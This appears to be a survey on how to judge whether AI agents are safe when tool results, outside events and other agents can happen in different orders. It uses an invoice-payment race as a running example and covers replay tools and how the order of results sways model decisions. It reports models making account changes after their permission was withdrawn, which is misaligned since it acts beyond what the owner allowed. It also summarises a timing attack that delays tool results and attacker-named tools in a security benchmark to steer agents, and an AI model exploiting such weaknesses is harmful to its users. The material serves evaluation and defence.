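# Safe in every order, in sampled runs, or in at least one: pass criteria for AI agents whose events can happen in different orders

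## Execution orders and three ways to pass a safety test

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly requests an action, reads the result and decides what to do next. Before an agent goes into use, an evaluator may test whether it behaves safely, and a pass criterion is the rule for deciding from the results whether it passes. This rule is easy to write if events always happen in the same order. But many agents call several tools, share data with other programs or work beside other agents, so the same events can happen in different orders, and only some of those orders may end in harm. The evaluator has to decide whether to require one safe run, safety in all the runs they tried, or safety in every order that can occur.

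### The agent loop and its records

The language model only produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, a structured request to do something such as run a command. If the reply is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

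The model can observe the world only through this prompt. Each result in it describes the state of things when the tool ran, some time before the model acts on it. Early harnesses ran one tool call at a time. Later ones run several at once, and *ChronosAttack* (2026) notes that some pass each output to the model as soon as its tool finishes, so the infrastructure determines the order of results in the prompt.

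Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of both the model and its harness, because they produce the behaviour together. It distinguishes the transcript of a run (the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results) from the outcome (the state of the environment at the end). For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Questions about order require a fuller record than the transcript, which leaves out events the agent doesn't see. A trajectory here is the full record of one run: model outputs, tool calls, results and outside events, in the order they happened. The schedule, or execution order, is the order in which tool results, outside events and other agents' actions take effect.

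### An invoice and its three orders

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices. It checks that the vendor is approved (C) and then pays (P). A colleague in purchasing may revoke the approval at any moment (R), perhaps after noticing that the vendor's bank details are forged. Three events can occur in six orders, but the agent always checks before it pays, which rules out three.

| Order | What the check returns | What a careful agent does | Result |
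|---|---|---|---|
| R-C-P | revoked | withholds the payment | safe |
| C-P-R | approved | pays while the approval stands | safe |
| C-R-P | approved | pays after the revocation | unsafe |

In R-C-P the letter P marks the point at which the payment would have come.

The rule is that no payment to a vendor takes effect after the revocation of that vendor's approval. This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Lamport (2019) defines the term exactly in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*. A property is true or false of a whole sequence of states, and it is a safety property if a sequence satisfies it exactly when every finite prefix does. Any run that violates the rule therefore has a shortest finite prefix that violates it, and the last step of that prefix is the step that breaks the rule. In C-R-P, that step is the payment.

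"The agent eventually pays every valid invoice" is a different kind of requirement, called a liveness property. No finite record can refute it, since the payment might still come. A safety rule, by contrast, can be satisfied by inaction. Lamport observes in *Liveness*, a tutorial on specifying concurrent programs, that a program in which no process ever enters its critical section (the part of the code that only one process at a time may execute) trivially satisfies the rule that two processes must never be there together. An agent that never pays anybody likewise satisfies the invoice rule in all three orders, so its usefulness has to be measured separately.

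C-P-R and C-R-P are hard to tell apart. Both end with the invoice paid and the vendor revoked, so a grader that inspects only the final state must give them the same mark. In both transcripts, the check returns "approved" and the payment goes through. A model that reads the same prompt in both cases has no basis for deciding differently, however careful it is. A grader can distinguish the safe run from the unsafe one only by using the full trajectory, which includes when the outside revocation happened.

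Security engineers have long known C-R-P as a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it had not. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) describes the same problem between an agent's successive tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong examined by hand the correct sequence of calls for 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office environments. In 56 tasks, an early call read information that a later call relied on, and a change between the two calls could invalidate that information. Opportunities for the problem are therefore common, at least in tasks like these, but the count does not measure how often such changes happen.

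C-R-P is also an example of a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on the relative timing of events that nothing forces into a fixed order. John Regehr's *Race Condition vs. Data Race* gives the example of a function that moves money between two accounts by reading a balance, crediting one account and debiting the other. Each step is indivisible, but other parts of the program can act between steps, so the function can create or lose money. Similarly, the invoice agent's check and payment may both work perfectly, but an event between them can still cause a failure.

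A program can be correct even when its events happen in an unpredictable order. *What Are Race Conditions?*, by Netzer and Miller, describes a program that handles commands from bank tellers, whose deposits and withdrawals arrive in whatever order the tellers type them. The program is nondeterministic, but it is still correct if each operation holds a lock on the account while it runs.

### The three criteria

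Some conceivable orders cannot happen. Netzer and Miller distinguish the execution that a program performed from the feasible executions it could have performed. For agents, the counterpart is the reachable schedule, one that can occur in the deployed system given its delays, locks and timeouts. If the payment system locks the vendor's record from the check until the payment, C-R-P is unreachable. Shortening the gap between check and payment makes a revocation in the gap rarer, but it remains possible unless something also blocks it. When Lilienthal and Hong fused pairs of tool calls into single tools, the average time between check and use in one environment fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

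Let S be the set of reachable schedules and ω the model's random choices in a run. Safe(s, ω) means that the run with schedule s and choices ω satisfies the safety property.

The one-safe-path criterion passes an agent if at least one possible run is safe:

∃ s ∈ S, ∃ ω: Safe(s, ω)

The sampled criterion looks at n runs that the evaluator actually carried out, and passes the agent if they are safe, or unsafe no more often than a set rate r:

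(number of unsafe runs among (s₁, ω₁), …, (sₙ, ωₙ)) / n ≤ r

Setting r = 0 gives the strict form, in which every run tried must be safe. The every-order criterion passes an agent only if it is safe under every reachable schedule:

∀ s ∈ S, ∀ ω: Safe(s, ω)

Suppose an invoice agent never errs, meaning that it always obeys the result of its check. It passes the one-safe-path criterion because C-P-R is safe, but fails the every-order criterion because C-R-P is unsafe. It passes the strict sampled criterion only if C-R-P does not occur in any test run. If that order has probability q in each independent run, all n runs are safe with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

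q can have little to do with the agent. Suppose that in each run the colleague revokes the approval once, at a random moment in an eight-hour day, and that 1.7 seconds separate the check from the payment. Then q is about one in 17,000, and a test of a thousand runs finds nothing wrong about 94% of the time. Now suppose the model and its instructions stay the same, but each payment waits an hour for a manager's signature, with no second check. Then q rises to one in eight, and a test of only ten runs finds nothing wrong about 26% of the time.

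Computer scientists have long distinguished between "some run" and "every run." The textbook *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) presents a theory of testing in which a process runs in parallel with a test. The process *may* pass if some computation of the pair reaches success, and *must* pass if every computation does. Success there means reaching a marked state, while passing the invoice test means never making a forbidden payment, but the quantifiers are the same. The sampled criterion differs from both because it covers only a set of finished runs, not all possible ones, so two evaluators can apply it honestly to the same agent and reach opposite verdicts.

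### Two sources of variation

A real language model can make mistakes. It draws each next word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different actions, and Anthropic recommends several trials per task for this reason. In R-C-P, where the check has returned "revoked", the agent may occasionally pay anyway. That is a fault in the model's decision, because the prompt contained the information it needed. In C-R-P, the model acted properly on its prompt, but the revocation came after the check.

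*Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes* (Piribauer, 2024) distinguishes nondeterminism from probabilistic behaviour in software and hardware generally. Nondeterminism comes from the operating environment, users and concurrent processes, while probabilistic behaviour comes from sources such as deliberate randomisation. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model that includes both. Each state allows one or more actions, and each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. A scheduler is a rule that picks the next action based on the history so far, and once it is fixed, only the probabilistic behaviour remains. A scheduler suits agents better than a list of events fixed in advance, because the AI model's random choices partly determine which events there are to order.

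Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues (2008), in *Characterising Testing Preorders for Finite Probabilistic Processes*, work with may and must testing for systems of this mixed kind. Each way of resolving the nondeterministic choices yields one number, the probability that the test succeeds. A test thus returns a set of numbers where it used to return yes or no. Suppose the invoice agent follows the result of its check 99% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The probability of an unsafe payment is then 0.01 in R-C-P, zero in C-P-R and 0.99 in C-R-P. The largest of these is the worst-order failure probability:

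max over s ∈ S of Pr[not Safe(s, ω)]

where the probability averages over the model's random choices and the maximum runs over the schedules. Read literally, the every-order criterion demands that this number be zero, which the 1% slip in R-C-P would already prevent. An evaluator can instead set a small limit ε and require the worst-order failure probability to stay below it. Quantities like this are routine elsewhere: Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe their use for communication protocols, where an analyst computes the worst expected performance over any possible concurrent scheduling.

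Piribauer's non-determinism score measures how much the schedule contributes to the spread in results. Let X be 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one. The first quantity needed is the largest variance of X that any single scheduler can produce. The second is half the largest expected squared difference in X between two independent runs whose schedulers may differ. The score is the second quantity minus the first, divided by the first, and it always lies between 0 and 1. For the invoice agent that never errs, a scheduler that tosses a fair coin between C-P-R and C-R-P gives the largest variance, 1/4. Two runs, one in each order, always differ by 1, so the second quantity is 1/2 and the score is 1. For an agent that goes wrong with the same probability p whatever the order, both quantities equal p(1 − p) and the score is 0.

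*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports experiments relevant to both sources. One used three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and added a permission that the account's owner could withdraw. In one condition, the withdrawal came immediately before the agent's first change to the account, as in C-R-P. Four models, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, made the unauthorised change in all twelve runs. The benchmark's scorer, which compares only the final database, gave every run full credit. In another condition, the withdrawal coincided with the agent's status query, which reported it, as in R-C-P. The same models made no unauthorised changes in twelve runs. The sample is small, with one run per task and model in each condition.

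The other experiment found errors made by the models themselves. Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs that were identical until permission lapsed or a condition it depended on changed. In one run of each pair the agent received no notice of this, and in the other a notice arrived before any write had reached the service. With the notice in the prompt, Gemma still completed the unauthorised action in 8 of 32 pairs, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did so in 3 of 22. The other three models never did. Gemma and Qwen both ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so these errors probably depend more on the particular tasks than on chance.

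### When the choice of criterion changes the verdict

The one-safe-path and every-order criteria give different results only if some possible runs are safe and others are not. The agent that never pays is safe in every run, so it passes all three criteria. If the colleague revoked the vendor's approval before any of the runs began, an agent that pays every invoice without checking is unsafe in every run. It fails the one-safe-path and every-order criteria, and it fails the sampled criterion at any r below 1.

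A scenario can have several reachable orders without producing mixed results. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has read a data snapshot as validated and is about to promote it. An audit update may change the snapshot's record before the promotion and leave the snapshot eligible, whereas a failed validation changes the record and makes the promotion unsafe. If an audit note (A) replaces the revocation in the invoice case, the possible orders are A-C-P, C-P-A and C-A-P. The vendor's record changes between check and payment in C-A-P, but a careful agent is safe in all three.

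With r = 0 and at least one test run, the criteria can also be ranked by strictness. An agent that passes the every-order criterion will pass any sample of reachable schedules, and an agent that passes a sample has at least one safe run. The first implication is guaranteed only for reachable schedules. If a test bench delays a payment longer than the deployed system could, it may produce a C-R-P run that cannot occur in deployment, and an agent that is safe in every reachable order may fail because of it.

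## What changes between two runs of the same agent, and what replay can hold fixed

An evaluator can run the invoice agent twice on the same task and starting data and get two different trajectories. Part of the difference comes from the language model and part from the order of events around it. To show that a particular order causes harm, the evaluator has to change that order and hold as much else fixed as possible. How much can be held fixed depends on where each difference comes from.

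### Variation inside the model call

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how, at each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder then draws one token with a pseudo-random number generator. If the generator's state, the model, the prompt and the arithmetic are the same, the output is the same. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draw is spread. At temperature zero, the decoder always takes the most probable token.

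Evaluators often cannot use these controls. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the endpoints for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 reject the temperature setting, so both models ran at their providers' defaults. DeepSeek's reasoning models accept the setting, but it has no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a check in which DeepSeek's R1, given the same prompt twice at temperature zero, reached the same final answer by two different derivations.

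Temperature zero does not guarantee identical output, even where it works. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains how the order of addition can change between runs. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size affects the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers. A small rounding difference can then change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and all later text builds on that token.

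The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 responses. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

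This remedy is slow. A job that took 26 seconds with the default software took 42 with the lab's better deterministic version. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that handled ten ordinary requests at 845 tokens per second but slowed to about 415 when an eleventh required determinism. That slowdown may explain why operators mostly keep deterministic inference for debugging. Deterministic inference also leaves some sources of variation. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes determinism as an open problem when the number of processors sharing a model changes. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows that even when a server handles one request at a time, its output can differ depending on whether it reuses stored work from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. Agent runs create many opportunities for such reuse,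 because at each step the harness resends the old prompt with a new result at the end.

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how often this noise changes agents' actions by restarting coding agents partway through their runs with the same model, the same history and temperature zero. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, departed from its original actions in 90 to 96% of restarts, and Qwen3-14B did so in about half. The two models used different compressed number formats, so the serving setup may explain the difference better than model size does.

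For byte-exact replay, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording details such as the model and tokenizer revision, the serving engine and its version, the numerical precision, the cache state and the batch policy. A customer of a hosted model usually can't see most of these, so the practical course is to count serving noise among the model's random choices (ω in the three criteria) and average over it.

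### Tool timing and the harness's defaults

A model can request several tool calls in one response. Suppose the invoice agent asks the harness to update a vendor's bank details (U) and to pay the vendor (P). A harness that runs calls one at a time, in the order requested, always updates the details first. If the harness starts both calls at once, the payment may take effect first and go to the old account.

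Popular harnesses differ in whether they run tool calls concurrently by default. OpenHands, a coding-agent framework, runs one call at a time by default, according to its documentation page *Parallel Tool Execution*. Developers can raise this limit, but the page marks the feature as experimental and warns of race conditions between tools that share state. Strands Agents, another framework, runs all calls from one response concurrently unless the developer chooses the sequential option. Its documentation recommends that option when order matters, such as when an agent takes a screenshot and then emails it. The same model with the same instructions can therefore have different reachable schedules in the two frameworks. The model also affects which schedules are reachable, because calls overlap only if it requests more than one in a single response.

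The harness also determines when the model reads the results. Oracle's Locus framework runs calls concurrently by default but collects every result before it queries the model again. This waiting point is called a barrier. After a barrier, a harness can list the results in call order or completion order. A harness without a barrier can deliver each result as soon as its call finishes, so the model may act before the other results arrive. The possibilities for three parallel calls that each take effect at a single moment are as follows.

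| How the harness works | Orders in which the calls can take effect | Orders in which the results can appear in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | 1 | 1 |
| Concurrent, barrier, results in call order | 6 | 1 |
| Concurrent, barrier, results in completion order | 6 | 6 |
| Concurrent, each result delivered on completion | 6 | 6, and the model may act after the first or second |

Delivering results in call order fixes each result's position in the prompt but not its content. If payment P is called after update U but takes effect first, the payment receipt still comes second in the prompt but shows the old account number. Delivering results in completion order also lets their positions vary, even when the calls are unrelated, and models can decide differently when only the order of results changes.

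### Timeouts, interruptions and other agents

Most harnesses limit how long they wait for a tool. PraisonAI's *Concurrency*, a documentation page for another agent framework, shows a slow call returning a timeout result instead of the tool's answer. Suppose the harness gives up on a payment after 30 seconds and the payment service completes it after 40. The model receives a timeout result even though the payment goes through. If the model or the harness tries again, the vendor may receive two payments. If the service had taken 25 seconds, the vendor would have received only one.

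A user who presses "stop" adds another event to the schedule. In Strands' sequential mode, cancelling partway through a batch prevents the remaining calls from starting. In concurrent mode, every call has already started, and a tool stops early only if it checks for the cancellation. If the user stops an agent during the first of three payments, the other two never start in sequential mode, but all three may go through in concurrent mode.

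Events entirely outside the agent, such as the colleague's revocation, can fall between any two of its steps even when the harness runs one call at a time, so C-R-P doesn't need parallel calls. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't keep a database row fixed or prevent a timeout.

Adding agents increases the number of possible orders. An OpenHands agent can delegate work to sub-agents, each with its own limit on simultaneous calls. In the documentation's example, a main agent starts three sub-agents with a limit of four each, so up to twelve calls can run at once. Setting each limit to 1 would make each sub-agent's calls run one at a time, but calls from different sub-agents could still interleave.

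### Working out the reachable schedules

The every-order criterion covers the set S of reachable schedules. In practice, an evaluator works with a list of orders, T, which may omit some reachable schedules or include unreachable ones.

T may contain orders that cannot occur. If the deployed harness runs one call at a time, an evaluator who tests an order in which the payment runs before the bank details are updated will report a fault that no customer could encounter. This false alarm can lead the developer to add an unnecessary lock or reject a safe agent.

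T may also lack orders that can occur. If the evaluator tests with a limit of 1 and the operator deploys with a limit of 4, the tests never produce the payment to the old account, so the agent passes and is deployed with the fault. Passing a faulty agent is usually the worse mistake, so under the every-order criterion a cautious evaluator can add orders that might not occur. An agent that is safe in every order on the longer list is also safe in every order that can occur. Under the one-safe-path criterion, extra orders can instead cause a faulty agent to pass, because its only safe order may be one that never happens in deployment.

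Timing measurements show which orders are common, but only a mechanism such as a lock, a barrier or a limit on simultaneous calls can rule an order out. The evaluator therefore has to check the harness's configuration and the guarantees of the services it calls, and check again when either changes. For example, an update that switches a default from sequential to concurrent execution allows new orders even though the model is unchanged.

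An evaluator who has listed the possible orders may still find some hard to produce. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that current agent frameworks rarely let testers inject faults such as tool timeouts. An evaluator can therefore easily leave orders that depend on a timeout out of a test, even when they know about them.

### Recording a run and replaying it

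When a test or an accident produces an unsafe run, a developer will want to reproduce it, but running the agent again may give a different result for the reasons above. Record and replay avoids this by saving the values that could change and supplying them again later. *NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes this from another practice also called replay, in which a live model receives the recorded inputs and answers again. That practice can't guarantee an exact repetition, because the model's new answers may differ from the original ones.

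Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, present a tool of this kind for language model agents. It works in the following steps.

1. The developer marks the boundaries in the agent's code, which are the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses what to run next.
2. During the original run, Chronicle saves the input and output of every boundary crossing, along with details such as the model version. It labels each crossing by name and occurrence, so the second model call becomes agent[2].
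3. In a full replay, the agent's code runs again and receives the stored output at every boundary. No model or tool runs.
4. In a cut-point replay, the developer picks some crossings to run live, usually with new code. Chronicle stubs the others, meaning that it answers them from the record.

One of their examples is a request to sell about $1,000 worth of stock. The trading tool read the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's first answer from the record, then runs the trading tool and the second model call live. It fails with the original tool and passes with a repaired one that caps the value of a trade.

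Chawla and Koul tried the method on six such incidents. The cut-point tests failed all six faulty versions and passed all six repaired ones. Tests that stubbed every boundary failed both the faulty and the repaired versions, because the repaired tool never ran. Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The cut-point tests detected 51 of them, and none of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through. Full replay gave identical runs in 20 repetitions. These results show that the mechanism works, but they come from three-step agents with simulated models, and the same people wrote the incidents, the repairs and the tests.

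Chronicle is particularly limited for questions about order because it does not capture parallel tool calls and checks only that the replayed code crosses each stubbed boundary as many times as the original did. If new code paid the vendor before checking it, rather than after, each boundary would still be crossed once, and with both crossings stubbed, the replay would not detect the change. Chawla and Koul suggest a lightweight fix, a checksum over the sequence of crossings, but the released version does not include it.

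*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, a replay system built for groups of cooperating agents. SymTrace stores a graph of which events depended on which, and separately stores the order in which they occurred, because the same graph may allow several valid orders. During replay, it compares the position and content of each request with the record and stops at the first mismatch. Everything after the chosen cut runs live.

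Luan and colleagues compared complete reruns with replay up to a cut followed by live execution, using 536 failed runs of web tasks with the model at temperature zero. Complete reruns reproduced the original failure 67.97% of the time, and replay followed by live execution reproduced it 80.78% of the time. Replay removed variation before the cut, but the live part could still differ from the original run.

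### State that the record leaves out

A replay that continues live also needs the right starting state, parts of which are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools fail at random. They restored each snapshot five times and continued with a fixed program in place of a model. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the current position in the stream of random numbers, so all five copies resumed from the same wrong position. After Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the correct position, every copy matched the original. The final grade was the same in every condition, so a check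 of grades alone would have missed the problem.

A later audit uses AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent acts by writing code. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, took all 71 failed runs from an archive of a GPT-4o agent and re-ran the recorded code without a model. They replayed each run twice in each of two settings, for 284 replays. One setting fixed the random seed at the start, and the other also reset the random number generator before every recorded interaction. A run counted as reproduced only if both repetitions matched the original's printed output, database changes and grader's verdict.

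By that standard the first setting reproduced 42 cases and the second 68. Most of the gap came from login-token expiry times in the printed text. When Liu and Lu compared only the database changes and the verdict, the settings reproduced 66 and 70 cases. The database rows differed in the four cases that still separated them. When only the verdict was compared, both settings reproduced 70. Whether a replay is faithful therefore depends on what the evaluator compares. Ignoring the printed text is risky with a live agent, which might react to it.

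Even the full comparison can miss a difference between a replay and the original run. In one case the two settings had produced the same output and the same database rows but different login tokens. Repeated logins had created 20 distinct tokens under the first setting and the same token every time under the second. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out with the current token and tried to use the earliest one. This worked under the first setting but failed under the second, where the logout had cancelled that same token. An evaluator who continued a live agent from these two apparently equal states could see an action succeed in one and fail in the other, and wrongly attribute the difference to the schedule. The audit covers one old version of AppWorld and does not estimate how often this happens.

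### Why a new schedule needs new model calls

A replay can reuse a recorded model answer only when it produces exactly the same request. ActiveGraph, the framework presented in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026), enforces this by storing each answer under a hash, a short fingerprint, of the entire request. If anything in the request changes, the hash no longer matches and ActiveGraph has to call the model again.

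A recorded model response can be reused in a different order of events if the model's prompt stays the same. Suppose the evaluator has recorded the invoice agent in the order C-P-R (check, pay, revoke) and wants to test C-R-P. The prompt is the same in both orders, so the recorded decision to pay is still valid. The evaluator can stub the model with that decision, revoke the approval between the check and the payment, and run the payment service live to see whether it rejects the payment. In R-C-P, however, the check returns "revoked", and the recording has no response to that prompt. The evaluator has to run the model again, and more than once, because an agent that fails 1% of the time will probably pass any single trial.

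The same rule applies to parallel calls. When a harness waits for all the calls to finish and lists their results in call order, changing the completion times of independent calls does not change the prompt, so the evaluator can reuse the recorded answers. If the harness lists results in completion order, every change in that order creates a new prompt.

After the first fresh answer, the rest of the record becomes unreliable, because the agent may request tool calls that it never made in the original run. In Gonuguntla's experiment, when another model took over after 30% of a run, only 3 to 8% of the remaining recorded steps came before the first departure from the original actions. When the same model continued, the figure was 27% for Qwen3-4B and 74% for Qwen3-14B. Changing the model is a larger disturbance than changing the order of two results, so an evaluator can't use these figures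 to predict the effect of a new schedule. But the experiment does show that an evaluator can't assume the old steps still apply.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) changes one step of a recorded run and then lets the agent decide everything after it again, many times. This gives a distribution of outcomes with a confidence interval. An evaluator can compare two schedules in the same way, by replaying the record up to the first prompt that differs, running many live continuations under each schedule, and comparing how often they end in harm. Tools for ordinary concurrent software, such as CHESS, can usually rely on one run per order if only the order varies, but an agent needs enough runs of each order to estimate a probability.

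## How the order of tool results changes a model's decisions

A harness can deliver the same tool results to a model in several orders, and the model may decide differently in each. Testing one order therefore gives little evidence about the others, even if no outside event interferes.

### Schedule invariance and safety

An agent is schedule-invariant if the distribution of its outcomes stays the same when only the schedule changes. For an outcome Y, such as the vendor that the agent pays, this means that for all reachable schedules s and s′ and every value y:

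Pr[Y = y | s] = Pr[Y = y | s′]

Whether an agent is invariant to the order of tool results depends on which outcome is measured. *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assesses invariance separately for an agent's search decisions, the documents it retrieves and its answers. An agent can retrieve different documents when the order changes and still give the same answer.

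An agent's decisions can be invariant to the order of tool results and still be unsafe, as when it pays a forged invoice in every order. They can also vary with the order and always be safe, as when the agent chooses between two approved vendors according to whose quote arrives first.

Invariance is not always desirable either, since the careful invoice agent's decision should depend on whether the revocation comes before its check. Requiring invariance is reasonable only when the results have the same content in every order and the order carries no information about the task. An exact Bayesian calculation on such results gives the same prediction in any order, but *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes them as a sequence with positions.

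An evaluator who knew that an agent was invariant to order could test it with far fewer runs. If an unsafe payment has the same probability in every reachable schedule, that probability is also the worst-order failure probability, and the evaluator can estimate it from many runs of any one order.

However, a single trajectory cannot show invariance. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes properties of one execution from properties of a whole set of executions, called hyperproperties. "No network write after a file read" is a property of one execution, since each run passes or fails on its own. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Schedule invariance is also a hyperproperty, because an evaluator who sees the agent choose vendor A in one run cannot judge invariance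 without knowing what the agent chooses in other orders.

*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) sets a similar requirement for security tests. Details that carry no information about the agent under test, such as the order in which the harness lists its tools, must not change the distribution of verdicts. Two runs with different verdicts prove a violation if the server is deterministic, but on other servers the difference may be due to chance.

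### Four reports in 24 orders

In *ChronosAttack*, Moafi and Vashagh describe an attacker who delays authentic tool results to change a model's decision. Their experiments also measure how much order matters when nobody is attacking. They wrote six synthetic decision tasks with three options each and replayed the same results to language models in different orders. The prompt told the agent not to treat arrival order as a sign of importance, reliability or relevance. In the main comparison, each model had 30 trials in the order the tools would naturally finish in and 30 in another order, fixed in advance to favour a target option.

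In the tree-planting task, the agent chooses among three programmes after reading reports on equity, heat reduction, tree survival and cost. The equity report supports one programme, the target. The heat report supports another, and the survival and cost reports support the third. The agent reads one report per turn and records a provisional choice after each one. Qwen3-235B never chose the target when the equity report came first, and chose it in all 30 trials when that report came last.

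Four reports can arrive in 24 orders. Moafi and Vashagh ran every order ten times per model.

| Model | Mutual information (bits) | Mutual information minus chance level | Disagreement, same order | Disagreement, different orders | Target rate, lowest to highest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.15 | 0.07 | 10% | 13% | 0–40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.49 | 0.40 | 9% | 30% | 0–100% |
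| Qwen3-235B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 7% | 52% | 0–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 27% | 47% | 0–100% |

Mutual information measures how much knowing the order reduces uncertainty about the choice. It is zero if the two are independent. If the three options were equally common and the order fully determined the choice, it would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

Small samples produce some mutual information by chance. To find out how much, Moafi and Vashagh shuffled the order labels 999 times and recalculated it each time. The shuffled data averaged 0.08 to 0.10 bits, which is about half of Terra's 0.15. For every model, the real value was well outside the usual range of the shuffled values (p = 0.001).

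The disagreement columns give the probability that two independent trials end in different choices. Pairs of Claude trials disagreed 47% of the time when the tool results came in different orders and 27% of the time when they came in the same order, so more than half of the disagreement would have appeared without any reordering.

### What one alternative order misses

Moafi and Vashagh found that Terra chose the target in tree planting 3% of the time both in the order they had fixed in advance and in the natural order. They then reran whichever of the 24 orders had most often led to the target. In 30 fresh trials per condition, Terra chose the target 60% of the time in that order and 0% in the natural order. The fresh trials matter because the highest rate among 24 small samples is partly due to luck.

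An evaluator who can't test every order could miss a large effect by testing only the natural order and its reverse. Claude chose the target in 87% of trials in the natural order and 93% in the reverse, with 15 trials of each, but never chose it in an order that swapped three of the six pairs of reports. The number of swapped pairs doesn't reliably predict the target rate either. Qwen chose the target in every trial of one order with three swapped pairs and in no trial of another such order.

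Averages can also hide the worst order. Terra's disagreement was only three points higher across different orders than within the same order, although one order raised the target rate from 0 to 60%. If the target were a forbidden action, the 60% rate would be the one that matters under the every-order criterion.

Results for one model don't transfer to another. In a cloud-backup task, the same change of order raised Claude's target rate from 47% to 93% and lowered Gemini's from 100% to 7%. An inconclusive result also doesn't show that order has no effect. In a microgrid management task, changing the order raised Gemini's target rate by 20 percentage points, but with 30 trials per order, the 95% confidence interval ran from −1 to +39 points.

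### Remedies that fix or remove the order

*ChronosAttack* compares four changes to the harness, each of which stops tool timing from determining the order in which the model reads reports. The last column gives the target rate with each change and, for comparison, the rate when reports arrive one at a time in their natural order.

| Remedy | What the harness does | Target rate in tree planting |
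|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Waits for all four reports and presents them together in the natural order | Gemini 60%, against 37% |
| Random order | Draws a new order for each decision | Qwen 40%, against 0% |
| Vote | Asks in all 24 orders and accepts a choice with at least 16 votes | Qwen 70%, against 0% |
| Order-invariant synthesis | Summarises each report in a separate call, then presents the summaries in a fixed order | Terra 3%, against 0%; the other models at or below their natural rates |

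The barrier's fixed arrangement can favour an option. Gemini received the reports in their natural order in both conditions, and the only change was from four turns to one prompt. With 30 trials per condition, the rise from 37% to 60% could be chance. Qwen's shifts are too large to be chance. They occur because about half of the 24 orders lead Qwen to the target, so a random order often does too.

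Bounite and Iklassov found a clearer case of a harmful fixed order in Agent Security Bench, a benchmark that offers an agent two legitimate tools and one from an attacker. Sorting the tools by name rather than in reverse order raised the number of successful attacks on the small model Llama-3.1-8B from 118 to 193 out of 400. The attackers' tools all have names that begin with a capital letter, which standard sorting puts first, and the model tended to call the first tool listed. This experiment varied the order of tools rather than results, but an evaluator testing a barrier likewise has to use the fixed order that the operator will deploy.

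Order-invariant synthesis resisted steering best and needed five or six model calls per decision, while the vote needed 24. It also shifted about 30% of the probability among Gemini's options when there was no attack. The task has no correct answer, so there is no way to tell whether the new choices were better or worse.

*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) builds the same idea into small, fast models that pick one option from a list. Tree attention lets the model relate each option to the question but not to the other options, so their order cannot affect the result. Adding it to a finished model without retraining lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. It is an open question whether tree attention would work for an agent that has to weigh several reports against each other.

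### Tasks where a changed decision is an error

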